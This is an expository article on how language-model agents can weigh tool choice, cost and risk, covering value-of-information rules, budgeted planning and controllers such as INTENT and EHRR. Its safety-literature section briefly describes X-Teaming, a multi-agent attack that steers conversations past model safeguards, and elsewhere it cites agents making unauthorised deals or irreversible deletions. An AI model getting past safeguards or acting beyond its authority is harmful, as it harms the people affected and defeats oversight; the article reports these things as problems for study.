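# Planning tool choice, cost and risk together in language-model agents

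## The problem and the terms it needs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works towards a goal by choosing actions one after another. Most of these actions are tool calls, in which the model writes a request to an outside program or service, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment system, and gets a result back. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and continues until it decides the job is finished.

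For each tool call, a language-model agent has to choose a tool and judge whether the call is worth the money and other resources it uses and the damage it might do. Researchers have mostly studied these decisions separately. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists a single planner that handles all of them as an open problem.

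The problem became pressing only as agents came to do more. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first studied whether a model could select one suitable tool and write a valid call to it, then moved to long tasks in which an agent coordinates many tools, keeps track of what it has changed and recovers from failures. A long chain of calls, some of which write to a database, can do much more damage and run up a much larger bill than one search query.

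### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from its database. The agent's context, meaning all the text the model can read at that moment, starts with the request and descriptions of the available tools. A sensible first action is to search the database for customers who share a phone number. The search returns a list of pairs. The program adds the action and the list to the context, and the model chooses its next action based on this longer text.

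In symbols close to those of Xu and colleagues, let $h_t$ be the context at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action the agent takes there. An action is either a tool call $(d_t, u_t)$, which means tool $d_t$ with arguments $u_t$, or $\text{Finish}(y)$, which ends the run with the answer $y$. A tool call has two effects:

$$\text{Exec}(d_t, u_t; s_t) \rightarrow (f_t, s_{t+1})$$

It returns a result $f_t$, which the agent sees, and it moves the outside world from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, which the agent may not see. The context then grows to $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, f_t)$, where $\oplus$ stands for appending. A run with $T$ tool calls leaves behind a trajectory:

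$$\tau = (a_0, f_0) \oplus (a_1, f_1) \oplus \dots \oplus (a_{T-1}, f_{T-1}) \oplus \text{Finish}(y)$$

The feedback $f_t$ may reveal little about the next state $s_{t+1}$, which causes a good deal of trouble. Unlike a search, a deletion changes the database, perhaps permanently, but it may return only "OK".

A trajectory records what happened in one run. A plan, written $\pi$, is the agent's intended course of action, either a fixed sequence of calls or a rule that gives the next action in each context. One plan can lead to different trajectories because tool results are uncertain. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats each result as a random draw, so a plan that finishes cheaply on one run may need a string of retries on the next. A planner can therefore only estimate what a plan will cost and what it might break.

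### Tool selection and cost

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides tool selection into deciding when to use a tool, choosing which one to use and writing a valid call. When an agent has thousands of tools to choose from, much of the work is making a shortlist before the model is shown any of them. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Some systems turn the request and each tool's description into lists of numbers and keep the tools whose numbers are closest to the request's. Others train a small classifier to predict which tools are relevant, or give every tool its own entry in the model's vocabulary, so that the model chooses a tool in the same way it predicts the next word.

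These methods score how well a tool matches the request. The basic score includes neither the price of a call nor the damage it might do. Yang and colleagues also warn that aggressive narrowing may filter out tools the task needs. A backup tool seems likely to be one of them, because the request "remove duplicate customers" has little in common with the description "export a copy of the database".

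Cost, as the word is used from here on, means resources that a plan uses up. Fees are the most visible kind. Liu and colleagues give the example of a financial analyst who sets a spending limit for research on each stock. Web search is nearly free but noisy, so the agent may have to repeat it, while a premium data service is accurate and can swallow most of the budget in one call. Then there are tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and latency, the time the user waits. Yang and colleagues put the main items into one approximate formula:

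$$\text{Cost}_{\text{agent}} \approx \alpha N_{\text{tok}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{tool}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{tool}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{mem}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{mem}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{retry}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{retry}}$$

Here $N_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens the model generates and $\alpha$ is the money or time each token takes. Each $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the agent takes the corresponding action (using a tool, consulting its stored memory or retrying a step) and 0 if it doesn't. Only the first term applies to a language model without tools, while the others apply to an agent as well. An agent's token use also compounds, because the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next.

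The formula has no term for the user's attention, which an agent uses whenever it stops to ask a question. For many tasks, that attention is the scarcest resource, because the user delegated the work to avoid thinking about it.

### Harm, risk and overspending

Harm is damage that an action causes, such as lost data, leaked information or an unauthorised payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent agrees a deal with another organisation without its owner's authority. The other organisation acts on the agreement by shipping goods or committing subcontractors, and by then the owner can do little to reverse it. Risk is the set of harms a plan might cause, with their probabilities and sizes. A plan that often misfiles a record and a plan that very occasionally destroys the database carry different risks, even if their average damage is the same.

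Overspending means that total cost exceeds a stated budget. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports in which agents overran their budgets, and notes that a loop of failed retries can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched for overruns, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are. Overspending and harm need separate terms because their remedies differ, although whoever pays the bill would probably call overspending harm. A spending cap stops a retry loop but doesn't prevent a harmful deletion that costs a fraction of a cent. An agent can also do harm within budget by making an unauthorised payment.

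The research literature does not keep cost and risk apart, which makes it easy to misread. Liu and colleagues' planning system, INTENT, estimates the cost of the rest of a task, multiplies it by a "risk preference" parameter $\gamma$, and allows a call only if the product fits the remaining budget. They call $\gamma \geq 1$ "strict safety". Both terms refer only to overspending, so a free call that deleted a customer database would add nothing to the estimated cost.

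Xu and colleagues merge the ideas in another way, by counting risk as a possible part of cost. Their general objective for an agent is to maximise the expected value of task reward minus $\lambda \cdot \text{Cost}(\tau)$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight and $\text{Cost}(\tau)$ may include, for example, the number of calls, fees or risk. This is legitimate, but somebody still has to decide how many dollars a lost customer record is worth, and the notation leaves that decision implicit in the definition of cost.

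### What the survey leaves open

Anand and colleagues state the problem at the end of their review of tool-using agents, where they list building "unified planning systems that jointly optimize tool selection, cost, and risk" as an open problem. They also list interfaces that combine perception, memory and formal verification, and benchmarks that measure success from start to finish under realistic constraints such as latency limits, system failures and safety requirements. They give no formula for the planner and don't define cost or risk at that point.

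The sentence follows a review of separate bodies of work. On planning and tool search, Anand and colleagues cover systems such as Chain-of-Abstraction, in which the model writes a plan with blanks and then fills them by calling tools. ToolChain searches possible sequences of tool calls with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that follows the most promising partial route first. These systems are designed to reach the right answer, although ToolChain also cuts running time.

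Their review of resource management is about computation. One study of software-engineering agents found that excessive reasoning often delays action, and that simple methods of favouring runs with less of it raised success rates by nearly 30%. Dynasor, a system that allocates compute according to each query's progress, stops unpromising queries early and saves up to half the compute.

Safety is a third literature with its own systems. GuardReasoner is a safety model, trained on 460,000 steps, that reasons about what it checks, whereas older filters apply fixed criteria. X-Teaming is an attack system in which a group of cooperating agents steers a conversation over many turns to get past a model's safeguards, and it almost always succeeds. Most of this work assumes an adversary and deals much less with accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong thing while carrying out a legitimate request.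 A planner for everyday work would need to estimate the risk of such accidents.

A few months earlier, Xu and colleagues had similarly argued that planning, safety and efficiency are often studied separately, even though working agents depend on how the three interact. They list joint optimisation of cost, latency and quality as an open problem, but leave out risk.

The lack of benchmarks is part of the same problem. A test that counts only completed tasks doesn't reward precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, so a reckless plan and a careful one can get the same score. Without a test that penalizes both waste and damage, it would be hard to tell whether a joint planner was any better than its separate parts.

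### Why separate optimisers can produce a bad plan

In the example of the duplicate customer records, a planner that optimizes only for finishing the task will soon find a plan that searches for records with the same phone number, keeps the newer of each pair and deletes the other.

A cost optimiser then drops the backup from the route, because a backup takes time and storage and contributes nothing to the result on a run where nothing goes wrong. Real planners work in a similar way. The one in *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) generates several candidate plans, discards those that fail a validity check and selects the one with the lowest cost. The check tests whether the steps fit together, so a plan that deletes records without a backup would pass.

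A safety optimiser then checks what is left. It flags permanent deletions based on a guess that two records with the same phone number describe the same person, when sometimes they describe a father and son. The safest option is to ask a person about every record, but that leaves the company with the chore it wanted the agent to do.

Each optimiser met its own objective, but the plan is still bad. A much better plan would back up the database, merge the obvious duplicates, look up further details on the doubtful ones, and ask a person only about those that stay unclear. This plan works because the backup lets someone repair a wrong merge, so the agent no longer needs permission for each one. The cost optimiser doesn't account for this benefit and treats the backup only as an expense. The safety optimiser would accept a backup, but if it doesn't account for the demand on human attention, nothing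 makes it drop the questions afterwards. Reversing the order doesn't help much, because the cost optimiser then either removes both the backup and the questions or, if it isn't allowed to, keeps both.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act, and that standard shows the same dependence. Every claim an action relies on must meet one of several conditions before the user loses the chance to object. The agent's own observations may settle the claim, the user may decide it when asked, or the agent may disclose it while the action can still be undone. The last condition cannot be met for a permanent deletion unless there is a backup. Reading about a batch of merges afterwards takes a user far less time than approving each one beforehand.

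A fixed rule such as "always back up before deleting" would be enough for this task, and sensible engineers write such rules. But the rule doesn't determine how many questions to ask once the backup exists, and it has no counterpart for email, because a sent email can't be unsent.

There is also some experimental evidence that a working safety mechanism does not solve the cost problem. *LazyAgent* (2026) tested this on purpose-built tasks with up to four possible irreversible orders, each of which needed an investigation first. A barrier blocked every order until the run had produced the evidence to justify it, and exactly one irreversible act took place under every strategy. But the barrier did not reduce wasted investigation. With four possible orders, the strategies that investigated everything in advance incurred 86 units of cost, against 26 for the one that investigated on demand. The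 task design fixes the size of that gap, so the exact figures mean little in themselves.

### The parts of a joint planner

A planner that could find the better plan has to compare whole plans on all counts. Write $S(\pi)$ for the probability that plan $\pi$ succeeds, $C(\pi)$ for its cost and $R(\pi)$ for its risk. The planner looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; J\big(S(\pi), C(\pi), R(\pi)\big)$$

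where $J$ is the joint objective, the rule that ranks plans. To do this it needs:

1. an estimate of success;
2. an estimate of cost;
3. an estimate of risk;
4. a rule for combining them;
5. a search over possible plans.

The agent needs these estimates before it acts, and it can't get them for a permanent deletion by trying the call. One answer is a world model, which predicts what a tool call would return or change without making the call. Liu and colleagues use one in INTENT to forecast spending. They concede that it may get facts wrong, such as a stock price, but argue that it predicts the form of a result well enough to show which calls the agent would make next. That may be enough for estimating cost, but it seems less promising for risk, which can depend entirely on one fact, such as whether two records belong to the same customer.

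A planner could combine the terms in a weighted sum, or it could set a limit on harm that applies however much a plan would save. Planners with all three terms have begun to appear. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that scores success, interaction cost and unauthorised irreversible actions separately before combining them.

An agent writes its tool arguments as free text, so the number of possible plans has no practical limit and no planner can check them all. For this reason, INTENT simulates only one future for each proposed call. Searching for a plan also takes tokens and time, which belong in $C(\pi)$. On a small job, a planner could easily use more tokens and time comparing plans than the best plan would save.

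## Deciding whether a tool call is worth its price

At each step, an agent can call one of its tools or answer with what it already knows. When the tools only fetch information, as a search engine does, the risk of harm is often small enough to ignore at first. The agent then has to judge whether a call would improve its answer by more than the call costs.

### The value of information and of computation

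In 1966, Ronald Howard, a professor at Stanford, worked out how to put a price on information. *The Value of Information in War* explains his theory with the example of a person who has a $500 suit and faces a 10% chance of heavy rain. Going out without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50, so a $20 umbrella is worth buying. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy it only when rain was coming and would spend $2 on average instead of $20, so the forecast is worth up to $18. It would be worth nothing to a person who was going to buy the umbrella regardless of the forecast.

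The same reasoning puts a price on a tool call. Let $h$ be the agent's context, $f$ the result that tool $d$ might return, and $U(y)$ the value of an answer $y$ to the user. The value of information is

$$\text{VOI}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,f]\Big]-\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

The last term is the expected value of the best answer the agent could give now. The first term takes each result the tool might return, finds the best answer given that result, and averages over the results. The agent should call the tool if $\text{VOI}(d)$ is larger than the price of the call, meaning all its costs converted into money. If several tools meet this condition, it should pick the one with the largest $\text{VOI}(d)$ minus price. If none do, it should answer without calling a tool.

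For a task that is worth $V$ when the answer is right and nothing when it is wrong, the formula reduces to $V(p_1 - p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the chance of a right answer without the call and $p_1$ is the chance with it. Suppose a task is worth \$2 and a search raises accuracy from 70% to 85%. The search is worth at most $\$2 \times 0.15 = \$0.30$, so if it costs 5 cents, the net gain is 25 cents. A premium database that raised accuracy to 95% would be worth 50 cents, but if it cost 40 cents, the net gain would be only 10 cents and the agent would do better with the search. No tool could be worth more than 60 cents here, because accuracy can't rise above 100%.

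Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to thinking. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they derived a formula for the expected value of one more step of search in a game, and *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) treats the subject more generally. A computation can change which action looks best, even though it brings in no new facts from outside. Its value is the expected improvement in the decision, minus the loss from the time it takes. For a language-model agent, this applies to calculator calls and longer reasoning, so the agent also has to weigh answering now against thinking more.

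The rule itself is simple, but the agent has to apply it before the call, when it knows neither $p_0$ nor $p_1$.

### How well models judge a call unaided

Most agents let the language model decide whether to call a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how good these decisions are. They gave seven models the same questions under three conditions: without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice left to the model. The tools were web search and a calculator, with three sets of questions for each.

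The first two conditions show what a call was worth. A model has a *need* for the tool if its unaided answer falls below an acceptable standard. The *utility* of the call is the score with the tool minus the score without it. *Affordability* is whether that gain justifies the cost. Need sets an upper limit on utility, for the same reason that no tool in the $2 example could be worth more than 60 cents.

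The table gives some of the scores and, in brackets, the share of questions on which the model called the tool. "Best in hindsight" means calling the tool only where the call turned out to help.

| Model and task | Never call | Always call | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, describing people and things | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, same task | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
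| Mistral 3.1 24B, same task | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5, short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B, hard arithmetic | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.51 (5%) | 0.57 (5%) |

On the first task, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but largely on the wrong questions, and it scored no better than if it had never searched. No real agent could reach the hindsight score, because it comes from choosing after both answers are graded and so also benefits from luck. Still, some of the models' choices were plainly poor. Mistral, for example, never searched on a task where searching every time would have added 13 points.

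The table also shows calls that made the answer worse. Howard's theory rules this out because an ideal reasoner can always ignore a useless result, but language models are less able to do so. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search results, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got a perfect factuality score. With search results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about the club instead and scored 0.58. Across the describing task, forced searching improved 44% of this model's answers where it needed help and worsened 32% of those where it didn't.

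The models' own reports of whether they needed help were also unreliable. Their replies changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. Another language model graded the open-ended answers, and a check by three people was too limited to establish how reliable those grades are. But the arithmetic questions have exact answers, and there too several models called the calculator on nearly every multiplication, including ones they could do without it.

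When the prompt gave a budget and the cost of each call, most models got slightly less benefit from their calls than they did without that information, and Llama and Mistral got much less.

### Estimating the gain before the call

Models judge tool calls badly on their own. One remedy is to estimate $p_0$ and $p_1$ separately and base the decision on the estimates. Wu and colleagues tried to get these estimates from the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers it computes from the question before writing its first word. They trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the model would need help, using questions for which they had already graded the model's unaided answer.

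On the describing task, the classifier raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, matching the score for searching every time with 28% fewer searches. On hard arithmetic, however, it lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. It sent 43% of the questions to the calculator, and although Mistral may well have needed help with those questions, it handles the calculator badly.

A second classifier, trained to predict utility directly, was less reliable. This makes sense because need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. In the formula, $p_0$ is therefore much easier to estimate than $p_1$.

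Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, put the estimates into the prompt and let the model reason about them. Their version of cost is a discount. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each step of exploration multiplies that reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In their question-answering task, the agent can look something up once before it answers, and it should do so when

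$$\gamma \cdot p_{\text{ret}} \geq p_{\text{da}}$$

where $p_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance of a correct answer after retrieval and $p_{\text{da}}$ the chance when answering directly. With the earlier figures of 85% and 70%, retrieval pays if $\gamma$ is at least 0.82. This agrees with the rule in dollars. On a $2 task, that discount takes about 35 cents from each correct answer, and since 85% of answers are correct, the average charge is 30 cents.

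The two rules give different results on tasks where the agent will probably fail anyway, because the discount reduces the reward only for correct answers. If retrieval raised the chance of success from 1% to 2%, it would be worth buying under the discount rule at any price below half the reward, or $1 on a $2 task. But a real search provider charges whether or not the agent succeeds, so the improvement is worth only 2 cents.

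To get $p_{\text{da}}$, Ding and colleagues ask the model how confident it is and correct the reply with a curve fitted to earlier questions. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. They use a single value of $p_{\text{ret}}$ for all questions, so the method doesn't predict which questions retrieval would help most.

They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions about obscure facts, with $\gamma$ varying between 0.1 and 0.65. With step-by-step reasoning off, the model looked things up 97.7% of the time and got the most answers right, but its average discounted reward was only 0.244. Turning reasoning on raised the reward to 0.283, and adding the probabilities raised it to 0.293. The last gain is small, but the model also retrieved more often when the discount for retrieving was mild and less often when it was steep,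 as it should.

A cleaner test used a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can guess which box it is or first open a box to check, which multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor $\gamma$. The best policy is to guess once some box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most likely box. When given the probabilities, the model followed this policy in 94% of cases with reasoning on and 20% with it off. So even a small model can do the arithmetic if it has the probabilities and can reason before answering.

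In a third task, the agent had to read a data file of unknown format, and could test its guesses about the format first or run the code straight away. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards over many attempts, always tested first, however large the penalty for testing. An agent that also received format probabilities, which a separate small model had predicted from the file's name, sometimes ran the code straight away. Its reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent that always tested.

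### Choosing among actions and tools

An agent with more than one tool has to compare its options on a common scale. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, use a controller that scores five possible actions at every step: respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify and stop. It picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$U(a) = \text{Gain}(a) - \lambda_1\,\text{StepCost}(a) - \lambda_2\,\text{Uncertainty}(a) - \lambda_3\,\text{Redundancy}(a)$$

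Gain is the language model's estimate of how much the action would help. StepCost is a rough stand-in for the cost of another step. Uncertainty reflects how unsure the model is that it has enough evidence, and counts against stopping early. Redundancy penalizes repeating an earlier action. An operator can adjust the weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, for example to make a service faster.

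This score resembles the value-of-information rule with added terms for uncertainty and repetition. A good estimate of gain would make both terms unnecessary, since it would already reflect that a search has value because the agent is uncertain and that repeating one adds little. They compensate for a poor estimate, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that their terms are calibrated. In their tests, the correlation with the quality of the final answer was only 0.15 for estimated gain and 0.01 for uncertainty. The score helps explain why the controller chose an action, but it can't be used to show that a call is worth 30 cents.

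The comparison gets harder with hundreds of tools, many of which look relevant but fail. Yu, Tang and colleagues present a router for this situation, called EHRR, in *Clearing MCP Navigation Fog with Economics-Aware Hierarchical Tool Routing*. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which servers offer tools to language models. When the model decides it needs a tool, it writes a short description of the job, and EHRR finds candidates in two stages.

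It first ranks servers by how well their descriptions match the job, minus a penalty for the time they are likely to take:

$$U_i = \text{Sim}_i - \alpha\,\frac{\text{time per attempt}}{\text{chance that an attempt succeeds}}$$

The expected time until a call succeeds is the time per attempt divided by the chance of success, since a server that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. For example, server A matches the job at 0.75 and server B at 0.85. An attempt takes 1.2 seconds on either, but A succeeds about 67% of the time and B 36%, so the expected times are 1.78 and 3.33 seconds. Each server's score is its match minus $\alpha$ times its expected time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, A scores 0.572 and B scores 0.517, so A is chosen despite the poorer match.

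EHRR then makes a price offer to each shortlisted server and drops those whose price is higher. It ranks individual tools on the remaining servers by a similar formula, but with the price of the call added to the time penalty, and shows the model the top three.

Price has almost no influence on the ranking of tools, because the conversion rate in the experiments makes one dollar count as much as one second of delay. A 2-cent call therefore adds the equivalent of only 0.02 seconds. Nearly all of price's influence comes from the filter, but the offer used there oddly rises with expected time, so a slow and unreliable server gets a higher offer than a fast one with the same relevance.

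Yu and colleagues tested EHRR on 95 tasks with 81 servers and 810 tools. It completed 48% of the tasks with Qwen-Plus and 62% with Claude Sonnet 4, more than double the rates of a router that matched only on relevance. Spending on tools fell by 36% and 52%, at simulated prices. Some of the improvement probably came from the search queries rather than the economics, because EHRR searched with the model's description of each job, while the other router used the user's original request. In separate tests that removed parts of EHRR, success fell from 37.7% to 31.0% without the price filter. It isn't obvious why, since prices were random within two broad classes of tool and so carried little information about quality.

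EHRR also chooses between tools without assessing whether the model needs one. A closely matching tool gets the same score whether or not the model could answer correctly without it.

### Where one-step reasoning fails

The rule so far values each call as if it were the last one before the answer. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption and show that it is "untenable in general".

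In the earlier example of duplicate customer records, an agent has to decide whether two records with the same phone number belong to one person. It estimates a 70% chance that they do, and a correct decision is worth $2. One company system holds the date of birth for the first record, and another holds it for the second. Each lookup costs 10 cents.

From one date of birth, the agent learns practically nothing about whether the records match, so each lookup alone has a value of zero, and the one-step rule rejects both. With both dates, the agent can tell a father from his son almost every time. Accuracy rises from 70% to nearly 100%, a gain worth about 60 cents, and the two lookups together cost 20 cents. By judging each lookup separately, the agent misses a net gain of about 40 cents.

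The opposite case, in which two calls return much the same information, is easier. If the agent makes one search and then applies the rule again, it will correctly judge the second search to be worth almost nothing. The rule fails only if the agent values both searches in advance and sends them together.

An obvious fix is to value groups of calls as well as single ones, but the number of groups grows very quickly. Twenty possible calls form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of all sizes, and these counts leave out plans in which the agent chooses its second call after seeing the first result. When calls share a spending limit, one call can also use up money needed for a better one later.

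Liu, Zhao and colleagues' controller scores only the next action, so it would find the pair of lookups only if the model's estimate of gain happened to account for later actions. EHRR also scores tools one at a time and relies on the model to request both dates. Ding and colleagues leave the sequence to the model's reasoning, which can consider two steps at once.

Even so, one-step reasoning can work well in practice. Russell and Wefald used it in MGSS*, a program for the board game Othello that soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way. Othello positions may suit the assumption better than lookups in separate databases do.

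### Paying to decide what to pay for

Estimating the value of a single tool call takes computation, just as searching for a plan does. In principle, the agent should first check whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that check is worth making, and so on without end. Any practical system has to stop somewhere and use a rule that takes little computation, without checking whether the rule is worth using.

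Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared their controller with ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with no separate scoring. On 200 questions that require facts from several documents, ReAct scored 0.266 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer and used 547 tokens per question, while the controller scored 0.236 and used 1,294. The controller made only 1.56 tool calls per question, so it presumably spent many of the extra tokens deciding what to do. The paper reports a 10.6% saving in tokens relative to an earlier version of the controller, but the improved version still used more than twice as many as ReAct.

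Estimates can take less computation. Wu and colleagues' classifier adds very little computation to each decision because it uses a hidden state that the model has to compute anyway. But training it requires collecting and grading answers beforehand, and it needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of GPT-5.5 don't have. EHRR converts every tool description to numerical form in advance, and then needs only one new conversion per job. Ding and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning, which uses many tokens, but their reward penalizes only exploration. If it also penalized reasoning, the improvement from 0.283 to 0.293 might shrink or disappear.

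For cheap calls, the agent can usually skip the estimate. If a search costs 1 cent and an estimate would rule out half of all searches, estimating saves half a cent per question on average, so the estimate has to cost less than that to be worthwhile. The saving is larger if unnecessary searches also make answers worse, as they did for several of the models above. If the call is a 40-cent database query, an estimate that rules out half of the queries saves 20 cents on average, so the agent can spend much more on it.

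## Planning many calls under one budget

When several calls draw on one budget, each call leaves less money for later ones. A call that was worth its price at the start of a task may be a mistake near the end, even with the same tool and question.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

Suppose an agent needs one figure, such as a company's total debt, and two tools can supply it. One costs $5 per call and returns the figure 25% of the time. The other costs $15 per call and returns it 90% of the time. If each try is independent, the average cost of getting the figure is the price per call divided by the chance of success. That is $20 for the $5 tool and about $16.70 for the $15 tool, so the $15 tool costs less on average.

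These averages assume that the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. With $50, it can call the $5 tool ten times, and all ten calls fail with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. It can call the $15 tool three times, and all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But with $10 left, it can't call the $15 tool, so the best it can do is try the $5 tool twice.

| Money left | Best next call | Chance of getting the figure |
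|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 tool | 25% |
| $10 | $5 tool | 44% |
| $15 | $15 tool | 90% |
| $20 | either | 92.5% |
| $30 | $15 tool | 99% |
| $50 | either | 99.9% |

The best call changes with the money left, so a rule for choosing calls needs the remaining budget as an input. In decision theory, the information that determines the best next action is called the state. For an agent on a budget, the state is the context $h$ together with the remaining money $b$. If $p(h)$ is the chance that the agent's best answer is right when it stops now, its chance of success under the best plan is

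$$V(h,b)=\max\Big\{\,p(h),\;\max_{a:\,c(a)\le b}\mathbb{E}_f\big[V(h\oplus(a,f),\;b-c(a))\big]\Big\}$$

The inner maximum runs over the calls $a$ whose price $c(a)$ the agent can still afford. Each call returns a result $f$, which extends the context, and reduces the budget by $c(a)$. For the two tools above, this is easy to solve by starting from a budget of $0 and working upwards, which is how the table was calculated. A real agent has far too many possible contexts for this method.

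The table also shows why the agent can't put a fixed value on a dollar. An extra $5 raises the chance of success by 46 percentage points if the agent has $10, and by almost nothing if it has $45. If the agent starts with $50 and must later buy a $40 report, it can spend only $10 on the debt figure. Using the $15 tool would then make the task impossible to finish, even though that tool has the better average.

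An agent that sends calls at the same time loses some of the benefit of tracking its budget. Three simultaneous calls to the $5 tool always cost $15. Making them one after another takes longer and has the same chance of success, but costs $11.56 on average because the agent stops when it has the figure.

All of this assumes the tries are independent. If the $5 tool has figures for only a quarter of companies and always fails on the rest, ten calls about the same company are no more likely to succeed than one.

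### How INTENT forecasts the rest of the bill

Liu and colleagues designed INTENT for tasks with a hard limit on tool fees. Their reward for a run is

$$r(\tau)=q(y)\cdot\mathbb{I}\Big[\sum_t c(a_t)\le B\Big]$$

where $q(y)$ grades the answer $y$ between 0 and 1, $B$ is the budget, and the bracket equals 1 if the run stayed within it and 0 if not. An excellent answer that goes one credit over the limit earns nothing.

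INTENT is a controller that accepts or rejects each tool call the agent proposes, after forecasting what the rest of the task will cost. A simple way to make the forecast is to let the agent continue with a world model in place of the real tools until it answers, then add up the prices. Liu and colleagues also tested this version, which they called Monte Carlo Oracle. Its forecast can be wrong because tool results are uncertain and it simulates only one future. If a simulated search happens to work the first time, the forecast leaves out retries that the real search may need.

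INTENT separates the agent's plan from its luck. It simulates an ideal run, in which every call gives the agent what it wanted, so that the simulation shows the calls the agent has in mind. The world model for this is a small language model that Liu and colleagues trained on 28,000 successful tool calls. A second small model then estimates the probability $\rho_k$ that call $k$ really would give the agent what it wanted. INTENT assumes that the agent will retry until it succeeds and puts the cost of that step at $c(a_k)/\rho_k$, as in the retry example. It accepts the proposed call $a_t$ if

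$$c(a_t)\le B_t \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{c(a_k)}{\rho_k}\le B_t$$

where $B_t$ is the money left and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the test is. After a rejection, the agent sees the forecast calls with their prices and chances of success, and proposes something else.

In one test task, a user wanted Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios for at most 50 credits. The agent proposed a 38-credit cash-flow tool and planned to follow it with an 11-credit tool for the income statement. The two calls' list prices total 49 credits, which fits the budget. But the cash-flow tool had only a 35% predicted chance of success, so INTENT estimated the plan's cost at about 121 credits. With $\gamma=0.5$, the budget check compared 60 with 50, and INTENT rejected the call. It also rejected a 7-credit substitute with a 2% chance of success. The agent then found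 a 9-credit tool, which INTENT accepted, and bought the income statement and balance sheet as well, spending 43 credits in total. Another agent, which had the same prices in its prompt but no controller, bought the 38-credit cash flow and a 23-credit balance sheet, and finished 11 credits over budget.

Liu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.5$ throughout their main experiments, so INTENT accepts plans with a forecast cost of up to twice the remaining budget. They reason that $c/\rho$ is a pessimistic estimate because an agent learns from failed tries. But it can be optimistic if a tool doesn't have the data and fails every time. Raising $\gamma$ reduced spending but also the number of completed tasks.

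The first condition alone guarantees that the agent won't overspend, because it blocks any call that costs more than the remaining budget. The agent can override a rejection based on the forecast by proposing the same call again. INTENT then allows the call if the remaining budget covers it, on the assumption that the agent really needs it.

### What the forecast adds

The test used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a collection of multi-step problems that agents solve with online tools. Each task came with about 20 relevant tools and a budget of 50 credits. StableToolBench doesn't include prices, so Liu and colleagues drew a random price between 5 and 50 credits for each tool. The average price was 27.5 credits, so the budget didn't quite cover two calls at that price.

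The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. The last column shows token use relative to an agent without any price information (set to 1).

| Method | Tasks passed | Within budget | Average spend | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 102.1 | 1.00 |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 43.4 | 0.56 |
| DFSDT | 44.9% | 100% | 35.2 | 1.14 |
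| BTP | 46.4% | 100% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| BATS | 53.0% | 100% | 35.6 | 4.13 |
| Monte Carlo Oracle | 58.9% | 100% | 27.1 | 2.15 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 24.9 | 1.70 |

DFSDT searches through possible sequences of calls and drops those that would exceed the budget. BTP sets a quota of calls for each tool in advance. BATS tracks the remaining budget and adjusts the agent's behaviour as it shrinks. With GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, INTENT passed 76.0% of tasks and prompting alone passed 48.5%. Prompting alone kept to the budget on 87.6% of tasks.

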